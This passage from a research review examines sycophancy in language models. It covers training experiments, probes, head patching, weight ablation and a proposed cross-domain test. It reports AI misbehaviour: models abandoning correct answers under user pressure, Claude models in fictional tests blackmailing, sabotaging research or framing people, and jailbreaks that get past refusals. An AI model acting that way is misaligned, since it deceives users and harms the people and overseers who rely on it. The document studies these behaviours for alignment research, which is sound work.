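| None | 96.7 | 98.7 | 94.2 | 71.7 |
| Resistance only | 6.6 | 14.4 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Resistance and acceptance | 73.5 | 89.4 | 14.0 | 70.3 |

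The model trained only on resistance almost stopped changing its answers in response to users, whether they were right or wrong. On safety questions, it accepted about one valid correction in eighty. Yet it would score by far the best on a test that contained only misleading users.

Training on both skills worked well on safety questions but poorly on knowledge questions, where the model still gave up almost three quarters of its right answers. This is probably because a model rewarded for both skills has to work out who is right. Llama got only about 37% of the knowledge questions right to begin with, so it often couldn't tell a good argument from a bad one. On the safety questions, the right option is always the safe one, so a model can learn to pick it without weighing the user's argument. Llama's accuracy on those questions before any persuasion rose from 72% to 89%, which suggests that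 it partly learned to do this.

The experiment can't show transfer between safety and knowledge because the training data covered both. But it does show how a gap between domains can arise without special effort in one of them. Llama was 2.5 points firmer on safety than on knowledge before training and about 60 points firmer afterwards, even though the training set contained more knowledge questions than safety questions. Someone who saw only the finished model would probably conclude that its developer had concentrated on safety.

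### Objecting for the right reason

A model can also learn to object without learning when to. Yin (2026), in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, tested this with claims that rested on flawed evidence, such as a survey that most people had not answered. The prompt told the model to act on the analysis and didn't ask whether the evidence was any good. A sound response would point out the flaw instead of going ahead. Yin compared four models, all with about 14 billion parameters:

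- an ordinary chat model from the Qwen family
- a model trained to reason at length, with no special training on evidence
- the chat model after training on 1,063 prompts, each paired with a fitting response
- the chat model after the same training with the responses shuffled, so that prompts came with responses written for other prompts

The shuffled version is a control trained on the same texts in the same amounts, so any difference between the last two models must come from whether the responses match the claims.

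| Model | Handled flawed claims correctly (%) | Rejected sound claims (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 25 | 8.9 |
| Reasoning model | 10 | 28.5 |
| Targeted training | 100 | 1.1 |
| Shuffled training | 5 | 91.1 |

When the prompt asked the ordinary chat model to evaluate a flawed claim, it answered correctly 75% to 85% of the time, but when told to act on the claim, it usually went ahead. The training closed this gap. The trained model identified specifically what was wrong with each flawed claim and accepted nearly all the sound ones. The model given the shuffled training rejected almost everything but hardly ever handled a flawed claim properly.

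The 100% comes from 40 responses to repeated versions of eight tasks, and the training used the same families of tasks. Other models rated the responses. None of the four models did much active checking of numbers, so the trained one may have learned only what a few common flaws look like. No user stated an opinion. The study therefore provides little evidence about transfer to new subjects, but it compares flawed claims with sound ones, which most studies of resistance don't do.

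For the other trained models where the same comparison is possible, the table shows how often each one rejected what it should have rejected and what it should have accepted. The rate of wrong rejections for two-name requests is based on only 20 requests per model, and the tasks differ between studies, so the contrast within each row matters more than the ranking.

| Trained model | Rightly rejected (%) | Wrongly rejected (%) |
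|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, two-name requests | 100 | 25 |
| Llama 3 8B, two-name requests | 99 | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, resistance only, knowledge | 93 | 86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, resistance only, safety | 99 | 99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, resistance and acceptance, knowledge | 26 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, resistance and acceptance, safety | 86 | 30 |
| Qwen 14B, targeted training | 100 | 1 |

For Llama 3.1, the second column counts misleading arguments that failed to change a right answer, and the third counts valid corrections that the model did not accept. The model trained only to resist rejects almost indiscriminately, on both knowledge and safety. The models trained on two-name requests fall in between, so their wide transfer to singers and writers may partly reflect indiscriminate rejection.

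### From sycophancy to refusal

Resistance might also carry over from one behaviour to another. If a model that defers less to users also refuses more harmful requests, the two behaviours may share a cause, and safety training could make a model firmer on facts as a side effect. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) tested whether sycophancy affects refusal, but not the reverse.

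Researchers fine-tuned three Qwen models on flattering and compliant replies. In some runs, they also added an internal pattern linked to sycophancy during training. Since the pattern already pushed the model towards sycophantic replies, the weights had less to learn. Once the researchers removed the pattern, the model was less sycophantic than when trained without it.

In the largest model, this cut sycophancy by 62.0% (53.5 percentage points), while refusal of plainly harmful requests rose by only 2.1% (1.7 points). These changes are relative to a copy that had learned sycophancy in the ordinary way, not the original model. In the smallest model, sycophancy fell by 43.0 points and refusal fell by 7.1. Adding random patterns instead sometimes raised refusal just as much.

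The link was stronger when each harmful request included a line that pressured the model by appealing to praise, trust or disappointment. Ordinary training on sycophantic replies had cut refusal of these requests by 8 to 28 points. Training with the added pattern recovered more than half of this loss in the middle-sized model and about 95% in the largest. The smallest model refused more often than it had before any training.

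These versions were a selection, and Wang and colleagues describe some of the training recipes as exploratory. Harmful requests were also among the seven kinds of conflict they used to find the pattern, so the two behaviours were not fully separate from the start. The contrast still makes sense, because refusing a plain request to help with fraud mainly requires recognising the harm, while refusing after an emotional appeal also requires resisting the person making it.

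In medicine, then, a model's refusals are a poor guide to how well it sticks to the facts when a user pushes back, because it could reliably refuse dangerous requests and still be sycophantic. Wang and colleagues didn't train refusal and then measure sycophancy, the test that matters most for the safety-tuning explanation.

Irpan and colleagues also used consistency training against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. But they trained the two behaviours separately and didn't test whether training one affected the other, in either direction. Their jailbreak results do show that training a model to resist jailbreaks can also make it refuse harmless requests. After they trained Gemini to match its own answers, the success rate of jailbreaks in one test fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. In another test, the share of harmless but suspicious-looking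 requests that it answered fell from 98.1% to 73.1%.

### Examples of good behaviour and reasons for it

Whether training carries over to other domains may depend more on what the examples contain than on their subject. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of training data for correcting a fault other than caving in to users. In fictional scenarios, Claude models had sometimes blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime to reach a goal. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 did so after each kind of training.

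| Training data | Approximate size (tokens) | Misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15 |
| Similar scenarios in which it also explains its values | 30 million | 3 |
| The same kind of data, but more of it | 85 million | 1 |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | 1 |

Every example in the first set showed the model resisting a temptation very similar to those in the test, but training on this set reduced misbehaviour by only a third. Adding the model's reasons to the examples reduced it far more. The advice data resembled the test least, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses it. Even so, this data worked as well as 28 times as much test-like data.

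The model trained on advice also did best overall on a broader automated audit of behaviour. Training on scenarios resembling the test improved the test score without a matching improvement on the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved more often than later models in situations very different from its training.

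The training probably worked because it combined good reasons with situations unlike the test, which leave the model less to memorise. Reasons alone are not a full explanation, because the model trained on the larger test-like set, which also included reasons, still did worse on the audit. The quality of the advice also mattered a great deal, since misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the company's constitution.

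Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was less optimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two views are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious method generalised poorly, and their successes come from older models and a few kinds of test. But Anthropic had already used their methods in newer models when Lindsey wrote, so the methods evidently haven't solved the problem.

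None of this work on Claude measured whether a model sticks to a fact when a user disputes it. If the lesson applies to sycophancy, a thousand examples of a model standing firm on drug interactions might do little to help it stand firm on other topics. Fewer examples in which the model explains why a user's insistence isn't evidence could generalize much more widely.

### What this means for a model trained on medicine

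Few of these experiments changed one feature of the training and then measured the effect in a distant domain. Anthropic's comparison of reasons and examples comes closest. Using the model's own internal activity or answers to build the training data also looks promising. In the factuality study, filtering data by internal activity transferred slightly better than filtering by reference texts in 11 of 12 cases, and Irpan and colleagues got better results with a model's own answers than with answers taken from elsewhere. Including cases where the user is right protects against stubbornness, but nobody has shown that it helps resistance carry over to other domains.

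When transfer is partial, a model can also show signs of both topic rules and a general disposition. Suppose a model keeps 40% of its answers under pressure in every subject, and its developer then trains it only on medical disputes. If medicine rises to 80% and half of the gain carries over, history rises to 60%. The 20-point gap is what topic rules would produce, but the rise in history points to a more general disposition. A researcher who tested only the finished model would see the gap but miss that history had improved too.

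## Evidence from inside the models

Resistance that carries over from one subject to another could come from a single mechanism for keeping to the truth, or from several that training happened to improve together. Behaviour alone can't show which, so some researchers examine the activity inside the model. We would expect to find the same mechanism across subjects if models have a general disposition to honesty, and a separate one for medicine if they follow topic rules. The knowledge explanation requires no honesty mechanism, only that the model holds some answers more strongly than others.

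### Reading a signal and changing it

A language model works through a text in layers, and components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer. They record the activations h for statements they know to be true or false, then fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that

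score = w · h + b

comes out high for false statements and low for true ones. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far the model's activity lies along it. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) fits a classifier like this to each layer and head, to find where the activity predicts that a model will give in.

Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen false statement above a randomly chosen true one. A perfect probe gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank statements backwards. AUROC measures only the ranking, but a detector also needs a threshold above which it calls a statement false. A probe can rank statements well and still have its threshold in the wrong place.

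An accurate probe shows that some information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it to choose a reply. For example, the activations for a question about warfarin probably also reveal how long the question is, which needn't affect the answer. The probe may also have picked up something that is only correlated with truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, not whether the model believes it.

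Researchers test whether a signal affects a model's behaviour by changing the signal and seeing whether the behaviour changes. They can add a direction to the activations (steering), disable a component (ablation), or copy activations from one run of the model into another (patching). These interventions can change more than intended. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a steering direction meant to reduce sycophancy captured agreement in general. When users phrased their claims neutrally, steering with it cut the model's agreement with correct but difficult facts by 30%.

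### Five kinds of truth

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested whether a probe trained on one kind of truth works on others. They used true and false statements of five kinds:

- definitional: a triangle has three sides
- empirical: water boils at 100°C at sea level
- logical: if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C
- fictional: Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor
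- ethical: judgements of whether an action, such as telling a jury the correct information, is wrong

They also collected sycophantic lies from Llama 3.3 70B, their main model. They asked it science questions without any pressure, then asked again with a short biography in which the user claimed expertise and stated an answer. A reply counted as a sycophantic lie if the model dropped its own answer for the user's. They paired each lie with a reply to the same question and biography, except that the user stated the answer the model already favoured. The model agreed with the user in both, so a probe couldn't tell them apart by detecting agreement.

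Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth worked well on the other four. A probe trained on definitions, for example, had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. But these probes did little better than guessing on sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. Probes trained on sycophantic lies also did poorly on the five kinds of truth.

A probe trained on one kind of falsehood may rely on features specific to that kind, so the failure doesn't prove that the model lacks a common signal. A single probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each one as the best specialised probe. But its training data included sycophantic lies, so its success doesn't show that it would detect a kind of lie missing from that data.

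The geometry of the probes helps to explain which ones transfer. For two probes with weights w₁ and w₂, Ying and colleagues computed

similarity = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

where Σ is the covariance of the activations in the test data. This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on that data. It predicted transfer almost perfectly (R² = 0.98), which is less surprising than it sounds, since a probe whose scores match those of a good probe must also be good. The ordinary angle between the two directions predicted transfer much less well (R² = 0.56). Two directions can therefore look unrelated and still carry much the same information.

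### General and specific directions

To separate general signals from specific ones, Ying and colleagues used a procedure with two stages:

1. Train a probe on all domains, record its direction, and remove that direction from the activations. Train another probe on what remains, and repeat.
2. Once the general directions are gone, train a new probe on each domain separately.

Removing a direction v of length 1 means replacing each activation h with h − (h · v)v, so that later probes can't use v. The first general direction classified 85% to 100% of statements correctly, depending on the domain. The second-stage directions worked well in their own domain but performed close to chance elsewhere. Further tests found directions shared by some domains but not others, so the model's signals for truth range from general to domain-specific.

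The researchers then steered Llama 3.1 8B along these directions while it answered 1,024 factual questions. They measured the change in the truth margin from De Marez and colleagues' formula, log P(correct) − log P(wrong). Steering along the specific directions raised the margin by 0.05 on average, and steering along the general one lowered it by 0.07.

Ying and colleagues suggest two reasons why the specific directions worked better. First, the test used factual questions, which resemble the data behind most of the specific directions, while the general direction mixed facts with sycophancy. (The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the margin even more.) Second, the general direction may be only a blend of the specific ones. In that case, a probe could read it but the model wouldn't use it, so it would help detect falsehoods but not prevent them.

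The effects were very small. A change of 0.05 raises the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 5%, which would rarely change a reply. The test also didn't involve users disagreeing with the model, so it doesn't show which directions would help a model hold firm.

### How chat training moves sycophancy away from other falsehoods

Sycophantic lies look more like other falsehoods in pretrained models than in the chat models built from them. Probes trained on the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the pretrained versions of two Llama models. They scored 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter chat version and 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter one. Two Qwen models showed the same change, but only when the researchers constrained the probes more tightly.

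Ying and colleagues suggest that this shift may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than pretrained ones. The link between the two is only a correlation, and it is doubtful that chat models are more sycophantic about facts. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, all three models gave up fewer right answers after fine-tuning than before it. The shift could also mean that chat training teaches a model to treat agreeing with a user and stating a fact as different activities.

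The behaviour of Llama 3.3 70B fits the knowledge explanation. It gave in on only 8.5% of questions, and less often when it was more confident in its first answer.

### Attention heads that serve both sycophancy and lying

A model that agrees with a false claim may have missed the error, or it may have detected it and agreed anyway. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) argues that models do detect the error, based on tests of twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In one set of prompts, a user gave a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asked whether it was correct. In another, on different trivia, the model judged whether a statement was true. Pandey ranked the attention heads in each model by how much their output differed between right and wrong claims.

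The two rankings largely agreed. Depending on the model, they shared between 40% and 87% of their top heads, whereas chance would give an overlap of about one head. In Gemma 2 2B, they shared 13 of the top 15. Silencing those 13 heads raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on true-or-false questions barely changed (69% to 70%). The heads therefore seem to help Gemma act on an error, but it can still classify statements as true or false without them.

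The shared heads don't have the same effect in every model. Qwen3 8B agreed with every wrong claim in the test, and silencing its shared heads reduced agreement by 61 percentage points. Its accuracy on true-or-false questions was 50% both before and after, no better than guessing, so those questions can't show whether its knowledge survived. In Llama 3.1 70B, replacing the shared heads' output with its average had no clear effect, probably because other parts of a large model can do the same work.

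Qwen3 8B provides stronger evidence than Gemma that models detect the error. Qwen gave in every time, yet a probe trained on its sycophancy prompts still separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.85. Gemma rejected most of the wrong claims, so a signal averaged over all of them might come mainly from the cases in which it held firm.

That figure seems to contradict the poor transfer in Ying and colleagues' experiment. Pandey suggests that Ying and colleagues' probes relied on details of each task. A simpler explanation is that the experiments looked for different things. Pandey's probes used activations from before the reply to detect whether the *user* was wrong, while Ying and colleagues' probes used activations from during the reply to detect whether the *model* was abandoning its own answer. A model could represent the user's mistake clearly without representing its own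 agreement as false.

### Training with a placebo

Pandey also tested whether training against sycophancy changes this signal, using direct preference optimization to train Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 2B on 1,000 pairs of replies to trivia claims. The preferred reply corrected the user in the half of the pairs where the user was wrong and agreed in the half where the user was right, so the model couldn't succeed by always disagreeing. As a placebo, Pandey gave further copies the same amount of training on the same prompts, but shuffled the preferred and rejected replies at random so that there was no consistent pattern to learn.

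Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral and from 52% to 28% in Gemma. The table shows how well a probe trained on sycophancy prompts then separated true from false statements.

| Model | Before training | Trained against sycophancy | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.836 | 0.843 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.674 | 0.648 | 0.676 |

The probe's performance hardly changed under either kind of training, even though real training greatly changed the models' behaviour. The models apparently learned to use a signal they already had better. Developers could therefore make a model firmer on medicine without improving its ability to recognise medical falsehoods. But the experiment used only trivia, so it can't show whether a model would learn to use the signal separately for each subject.

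### From multiple choice to open trivia

Pandey found the shared heads by comparing right claims with wrong ones, so these heads probably reflect truth more than the user's opinion. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked instead for the heads that carry the user's opinion. They tested three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from 15 subjects in science, medicine and engineering. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user named a wrong option.

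They then ran each question with the user's opinion and replaced the output of one head with its output from the run without the opinion. If the right answer came back, that head had helped to carry the opinion. To measure this, they took Δ, the model's preference for its original answer over the user's, and computed

recovery = (Δ after patching − Δ with opinion) / (Δ without opinion − Δ with opinion)

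A value of 0 means that the replacement did nothing, and 1 means that it fully undid the effect of the opinion.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the opinion began to affect the final token around layer 12 of 32, but the model's answer didn't settle until layer 17. A few early attention heads carried most of the opinion. Replacing the output of four of them reduced the share of questions on which the model gave in from 100% to 13.5%. In the other two models, the opinion was spread across more heads.

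The researchers repeated the test with open trivia questions, where the model writes its own answer instead of choosing from options. They also varied how the user objected. The table compares the heads that mattered in Llama in each case with those from the original test. The exception is the bare "Are you sure?", which they compared with the test in which the user names a wrong option after the model has answered.

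| Test | Correlation of the heads' effects | Top ten heads in common |
|---|---|---|
| Open trivia, user names a wrong answer | 0.85 | 8 |
| User names a wrong option after the model has answered | 0.73 | 8 |
| User describes the wrong option without naming it | 0.86 | 8 |
| User only asks "Are you sure?" | 0.27 | 4 |

The mechanism found in multiple-choice questions also appears in open trivia. Most of the same heads matter when the user describes the answer in other words, so the mechanism does more than copy a letter. But a bare "Are you sure?" works largely through different heads, several of which seem to suppress the model's original answer. This may explain why, in Blank and colleagues' study, preference training made OLMo 3 yield more to bare objections but not to objections that named an answer.

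Most of this mechanism comes from pretraining. Seven of the top ten opinion heads in Llama's chat version were also among the top ten in the pretrained version. Later training more than doubled the effect of the strongest opinion heads but barely changed the heads that retrieve answers. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) also reports that models follow cues in a prompt through a mechanism that forms in pretraining and is adjusted by later training.

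Chen, Ying and colleagues left out subjects that depend on calculation, so their results may not apply to computed answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave in most often on this kind of answer in Kumarappan and Mujoo's test.

### Removing a thousand weights

The mechanism by which a user's opinion changes a model's answer may not be specific to users. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that it is part of how models ordinarily revise their answers when they read something new. They first tested four recent commercial models on multiple-choice questions. The models adopted a wrong answer more often when a credible source, such as a textbook, endorsed it than when the user did. Telling a model that the user would never see its reply made little difference, which is evidence against the idea that it agrees in order to please.

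They then looked for the weights behind this behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. (Weights are the numbers that training adjusts.) For each weight w, they estimated how much less likely a sycophantic reply would become if they set the weight to zero:

predicted effect = −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

Here ℓ is the model's loss on the sycophantic reply, which rises as the reply becomes less likely. They averaged this over 512 examples of the model giving in, protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary tasks, and set the 1,000 highest-scoring weights to zero. This removed about one in ten million of each model's weights.

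The table shows the percentage of the time the models gave in, before and after. None of the questions had been used to select the weights.

| Test | Llama: before | Llama: after | Qwen: before | Qwen: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar wording | 57.4 | 37.5 | 51.3 | 29.4 |
| Familiar wording, new dataset | 58.9 | 39.0 | 52.4 | 31.7 |
| User wants a particular answer | 57.7 | 38.7 | 73.6 | 36.0 |
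| User challenges the model's answer | 84.7 | 48.6 | 38.1 | 14.8 |
| User gives an argument | 89.7 | 55.4 | 72.1 | 45.5 |

Zeroing the chosen weights made the models give in less often under every kind of pressure, including the last three, which weren't used to choose the weights. The models still did about as well as before on most other tasks. Zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect on how often they gave in. A small set of weights therefore contributes to giving in under several kinds of pressure, although the models still gave in fairly often without those weights.

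A probe for sycophantic replies generalised less well. It classified more than 99% of replies correctly on the kind of prompt it had learned from, but its accuracy fell to between 50% and 52%, close to chance, when the user challenged an earlier answer or gave an argument. Its AUROC was still between 0.75 and 0.82, so it ranked sycophantic replies above others fairly well. The signal had not disappeared, but the scores had shifted under the new pressure, which left the old threshold in the wrong place.

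Removing the weights also made the models worse at accepting corrections. When Llama was wrong and a reliable source gave the right answer, the source's influence on the log-odds of that answer fell by about half, from 6.14 to 2.86. The influence of a user's false claim fell by about a third, from 5.59 to 3.63. In Qwen, the false claim lost more influence than the valid correction. The intervention seems to have weakened the models' response to new claims in general, including correct ones.

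Shapira, Cheng and Orgad checked this by selecting weights again using only claims from reliable sources. Between 30% and 39% of the new weights were the same as before. Repeating the original selection with fresh examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, while weights selected for recalling facts overlapped by only about 1%. Sycophancy and ordinary updating therefore share some but not all of their weights.

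The commercial models showed a similar link in their behaviour. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer in 21% of cases and a credible source's in 27%, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 78% and 98%. Half of these answers were correct and would have fixed a mistake, so Opus 5's firmness also made it miss valid corrections.

### One honesty mechanism or many?

On factual questions, the evidence favours shared mechanisms. The experiments mostly found a common route by which claims in the prompt influence the answer, and a common signal that a claim is false, rather than a mechanism for honesty. Pandey's training experiment shows that a model can have this signal without acting on it.

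The mechanisms are less unified outside factual questions. In Pandey's experiments, agreement with a user's opinions used many of the same heads as agreement on facts but pushed the activations in an almost unrelated direction. Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary angle between directions can mislead, but by the same measure the heads' outputs for sycophancy and lying were much more alike. Removing the 1,000 weights also had no consistent effect on excessive praise or on validating users in personal matters. For Llama, the average rate of validation fell only from 93.7% to 92.7%. A model could therefore become firmer on facts while still approving of a user's conduct just as readily.

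Even one kind of sycophancy can have more than one internal cause. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026), steering the model while it processed the prompt closed 54.5% of the gap between its more and less sycophantic behaviour. Steering it while it generated the reply closed 21.0%, and doing both closed 74.9%, almost the sum of the two.

These divisions follow the kind of pressure and judgement involved, not the subject. But the experiments were unlikely to find a division by subject, because none compared a safety-tuned domain with an untuned one. Ying and colleagues pooled medical questions with physics and mathematics, and Pandey used general trivia. Chen, Ying and colleagues came closest. About a third of their multiple-choice questions were medical, and most of the attention heads that mattered on those multiple-choice questions also mattered on trivia. This makes a completely separate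 mechanism for medicine less likely, though averaging across subjects could hide a smaller difference.

Even if the user's claim influences the answer through the same attention heads in every subject, the model could still hold firm on warfarin because its knowledge is stronger there and the true answer leads by a wider margin. A safety rule for certain topics could also act separately by triggering a refusal. Wang, Zou and Wu found that less sycophancy did little to strengthen refusal of plainly harmful requests, which suggests that sycophancy and refusal are at least partly distinct.

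Most of the internal evidence comes from small or older open models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2. Outsiders can't inspect the activations of the leading commercial models, and Pandey's results at 70 billion parameters suggest that larger models spread the same computation over more components. A mechanism that relies on four attention heads in a small Llama model may be much harder to isolate in the models most people use.

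## How to test for general honesty

A test to tell the three explanations apart needs two parts. The first compares finished models across several domains, using questions of equal difficulty and users who are sometimes right. The second trains copies of one model on a single domain and measures how much their behavior changes in the others. Researchers have tried most of these pieces separately, but no study described so far combines them.

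### Deciding what to count

The word "sycophancy" is vague enough to make comparisons unreliable. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 94.3% of the 106 experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, but they disagreed about which behaviours qualify. The average rating of each behaviour was very reliable (0.96, where 1 is perfect), but a single expert's ratings were not (0.18). Experts mostly counted open or implied agreement with a user's position as sycophancy. They also counted open flattery, but their average rating for subtler deference to the user personally was close to neutral.

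Benchmarks for sycophancy can place the same model at opposite ends of their rankings. Ye and colleagues point out that SycEval, which tests models by disputing facts, ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while ELEPHANT, which measures how much models validate users in open-ended advice, ranked it as the least. A test of honesty should count only the times a model gives up a claim it believes because a user disputes it without evidence. Praise and emotional validation need separate tests.

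### Choosing the domains

A good test would compare perhaps four domains that developers have probably safety-tuned with four that they probably haven't. Comparing only medicine with history would prove little, because the two differ in much more than safety training. At least one of the untuned domains should involve high stakes. This could be structural engineering, where a mistake can kill people but developers have less obvious reason to train refusals. If models were as firm on engineering as on medicine, the seriousness of the subject would be a more likely cause of their firmness than safety tuning.

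Researchers should finalize the list before they measure firmness, to avoid circular reasoning. If a developer has published its training prompts, researchers can check the list against those prompts.

### Finding out what the model believes

A model can be honest and wrong. If it consistently dates the Treaty of Nystad to 1719 when nobody is pressing it, repeating that date to a user is a mistake but not a lie. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built this distinction into a test of 30 models on 1,500 examples:

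1. They asked the model about a fact three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no facts they added two indirect questions.
2. If the answers were consistent, they treated them as the model's belief.
3. A separate prompt gave the model a reason to say something false, for instance in a press statement.
4. They counted a lie if the model's statement contradicted its own belief, whether or not the belief was true.

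Among 27 of the models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The models date from early 2025 or before, so the method is now more useful than the scores.

Measuring beliefs first would also separate flips from deference. But MASK doesn't test how models handle valid corrections, because Ren and colleagues left out prompts that offered new evidence, which might change the belief itself.

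### Matching the questions

Researchers can then pair questions across domains by truth margin, the gap between the model's log-probabilities for the true answer and the false one. De Marez and colleagues did something similar when they compared models, using only questions for which both models gave the true answer a higher probability. Questions differ across domains, so researchers have to match each medical question with a history question that has nearly the same margin. They have to do this separately for each model.

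Test questions from different domains should also be matched by how hard they are to check. A remembered drug interaction could be paired with a remembered date, and a two-step dose calculation with a two-step calculation of someone's age. Familiarity may matter too. In *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026), a test on the forces in engineering structures, most models defended correct solutions to textbook problems better than correct solutions to new ones. It also helps to know which problems a model can solve by itself. The benchmark's raw scores overstated the sycophancy of weaker models because they included problems those models couldn't solve. On problems they had solved unaided, open-weight models rejected a correct solution under pushback 34.6% of the time.

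If medical training makes a model hold firm by making it surer of medical facts, matching on truth margin will remove that effect from the comparison. Researchers should therefore report both the unmatched comparison, which shows how firm the model is in each domain, and the matched one, which shows whether the topic affects firmness beyond the effects of certainty and ease of checking.

### Pushing true and false claims in the same words

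Small changes in wording can have a larger effect than a difference between domains. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) re-examined SycEval's finding that models give in more when the objection comes before their answer. At SycEval's two mildest levels of pressure, only the early objection named an alternative answer. When Gupta and colleagues added one to the later objection, the share of replies that matched it rose by 14 to 49 percentage points across five comparisons, and the effect of timing reversed in three of them.

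Even the position of a formatting instruction affected how often models caved. Gupta and colleagues took an instruction to reply with a single letter out of the pushback and put it in the question instead. On the same 36 questions, this raised the caving rate by 19 points in one small Qwen model and lowered it by 8 points in another.

True and false pushback should use the same template, such as "I'm fairly sure it's X, not Y", with only the names changed. If the wording is otherwise identical and the user gives no evidence, the model can tell a valid correction from a false one only by using what it knows.

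Testing valid corrections also requires wrong answers to correct. Models' natural mistakes fall mostly on hard questions, which would make the valid corrections harder to recognise than the false ones. To avoid this, testers can write a wrong answer into the conversation as if the model had given it. They can then use the same question twice, once with a right answer that the user disputes and once with a wrong answer that the user corrects. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a comparable design to test whether models correctly identify when a tool is worth using. They paired both a humidifier and a dehumidifier with a dry room and a damp one, so that every question required the same knowledge but the right answer changed. A model may treat a planted answer differently from its own, so the test should also include natural mistakes.

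In medicine, the claims should also vary in whether they urge caution.

| User's claim | Urges more caution | Urges less caution |
|---|---|---|
| True | Ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin | Most adults can take ibuprofen and paracetamol together |
| False | No adult may ever take ibuprofen and paracetamol together | Ibuprofen is safe with warfarin |

A model following a cautious safety rule would tend to accept both claims in the middle column and reject both in the right column. An honest model that knew the facts would accept both claims in the top row and reject both in the bottom row.

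### Asking both sides and varying the user's certainty

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, published by Matthew Buchan in June 2026, shows that a one-sided test can mistake a stable preference for sycophancy. Buchan put both sides of 25 topics to Llama 3 8B. The model consistently preferred books to films, agreeing 90% of the time that books are better and disagreeing about as often with the opposite view. But on seven other topics, including cats versus dogs, it agreed with both sides, 93% of the time on average.

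Buchan then steered the model's internal activity away from agreement. Sycophantic agreement collapsed, but agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, also fell by 20%. A test with only false factual claims would have missed this drop, because the model almost never agreed that the Earth is flat even before steering. The result comes from one small model. Agreement on the seven topics also fell from 93% to 5% when Buchan stopped asking the model to talk like a friend, so a comparison of domains should use the same prompt throughout.

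Users also differ in how sure they sound. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, published in April, changed only the user's stance and certainty, from "maybe" through "probably" to "certainly", and added no facts. Their score is

S = log₁₀[(p₊ + τ) / (p₋ + τ)]

where p₊ is how often the model gives a particular verdict when the user leans towards it, p₋ is how often it gives that verdict when the user leans away, and τ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a model blames someone in 60% of disputes when the user does, and in 20% when the user doesn't, S is the logarithm of 3, or about 0.48. A score of 0 means the user's stance made no difference.

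On moral disputes from Reddit, six models' average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3. The models usually moved further when the user expressed greater certainty, though Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned slightly against the user on debate questions.

The score needs no answer key, so it could extend the test to personal advice. But as Bhalla and Gligorić note, a model that ignored every user would also score close to 0. To check for this, they gave Claude Sonnet explicit evidence after a prompting method had brought its score near 0, and it still responded to the evidence. A test of facts could use the same levels of certainty in both the false pushback and the valid corrections.

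### Why the test needs valid corrections

Suppose a model gave the following results. The figures are invented for illustration.

| Domain | False pushback accepted | Valid corrections accepted | z (false) | z (valid) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5% | 20% | −1.645 | −0.842 | 0.80 |
| History | 30% | 75% | −0.524 | 0.674 | 1.20 |

A test that used only false pushback would rate the model as much more honest about medicine. But in medicine it also rejects four out of five valid corrections. To find out how well it tells right from wrong, researchers can borrow a measure from the study of perception:

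d′ = z(valid accepted) − z(false accepted)

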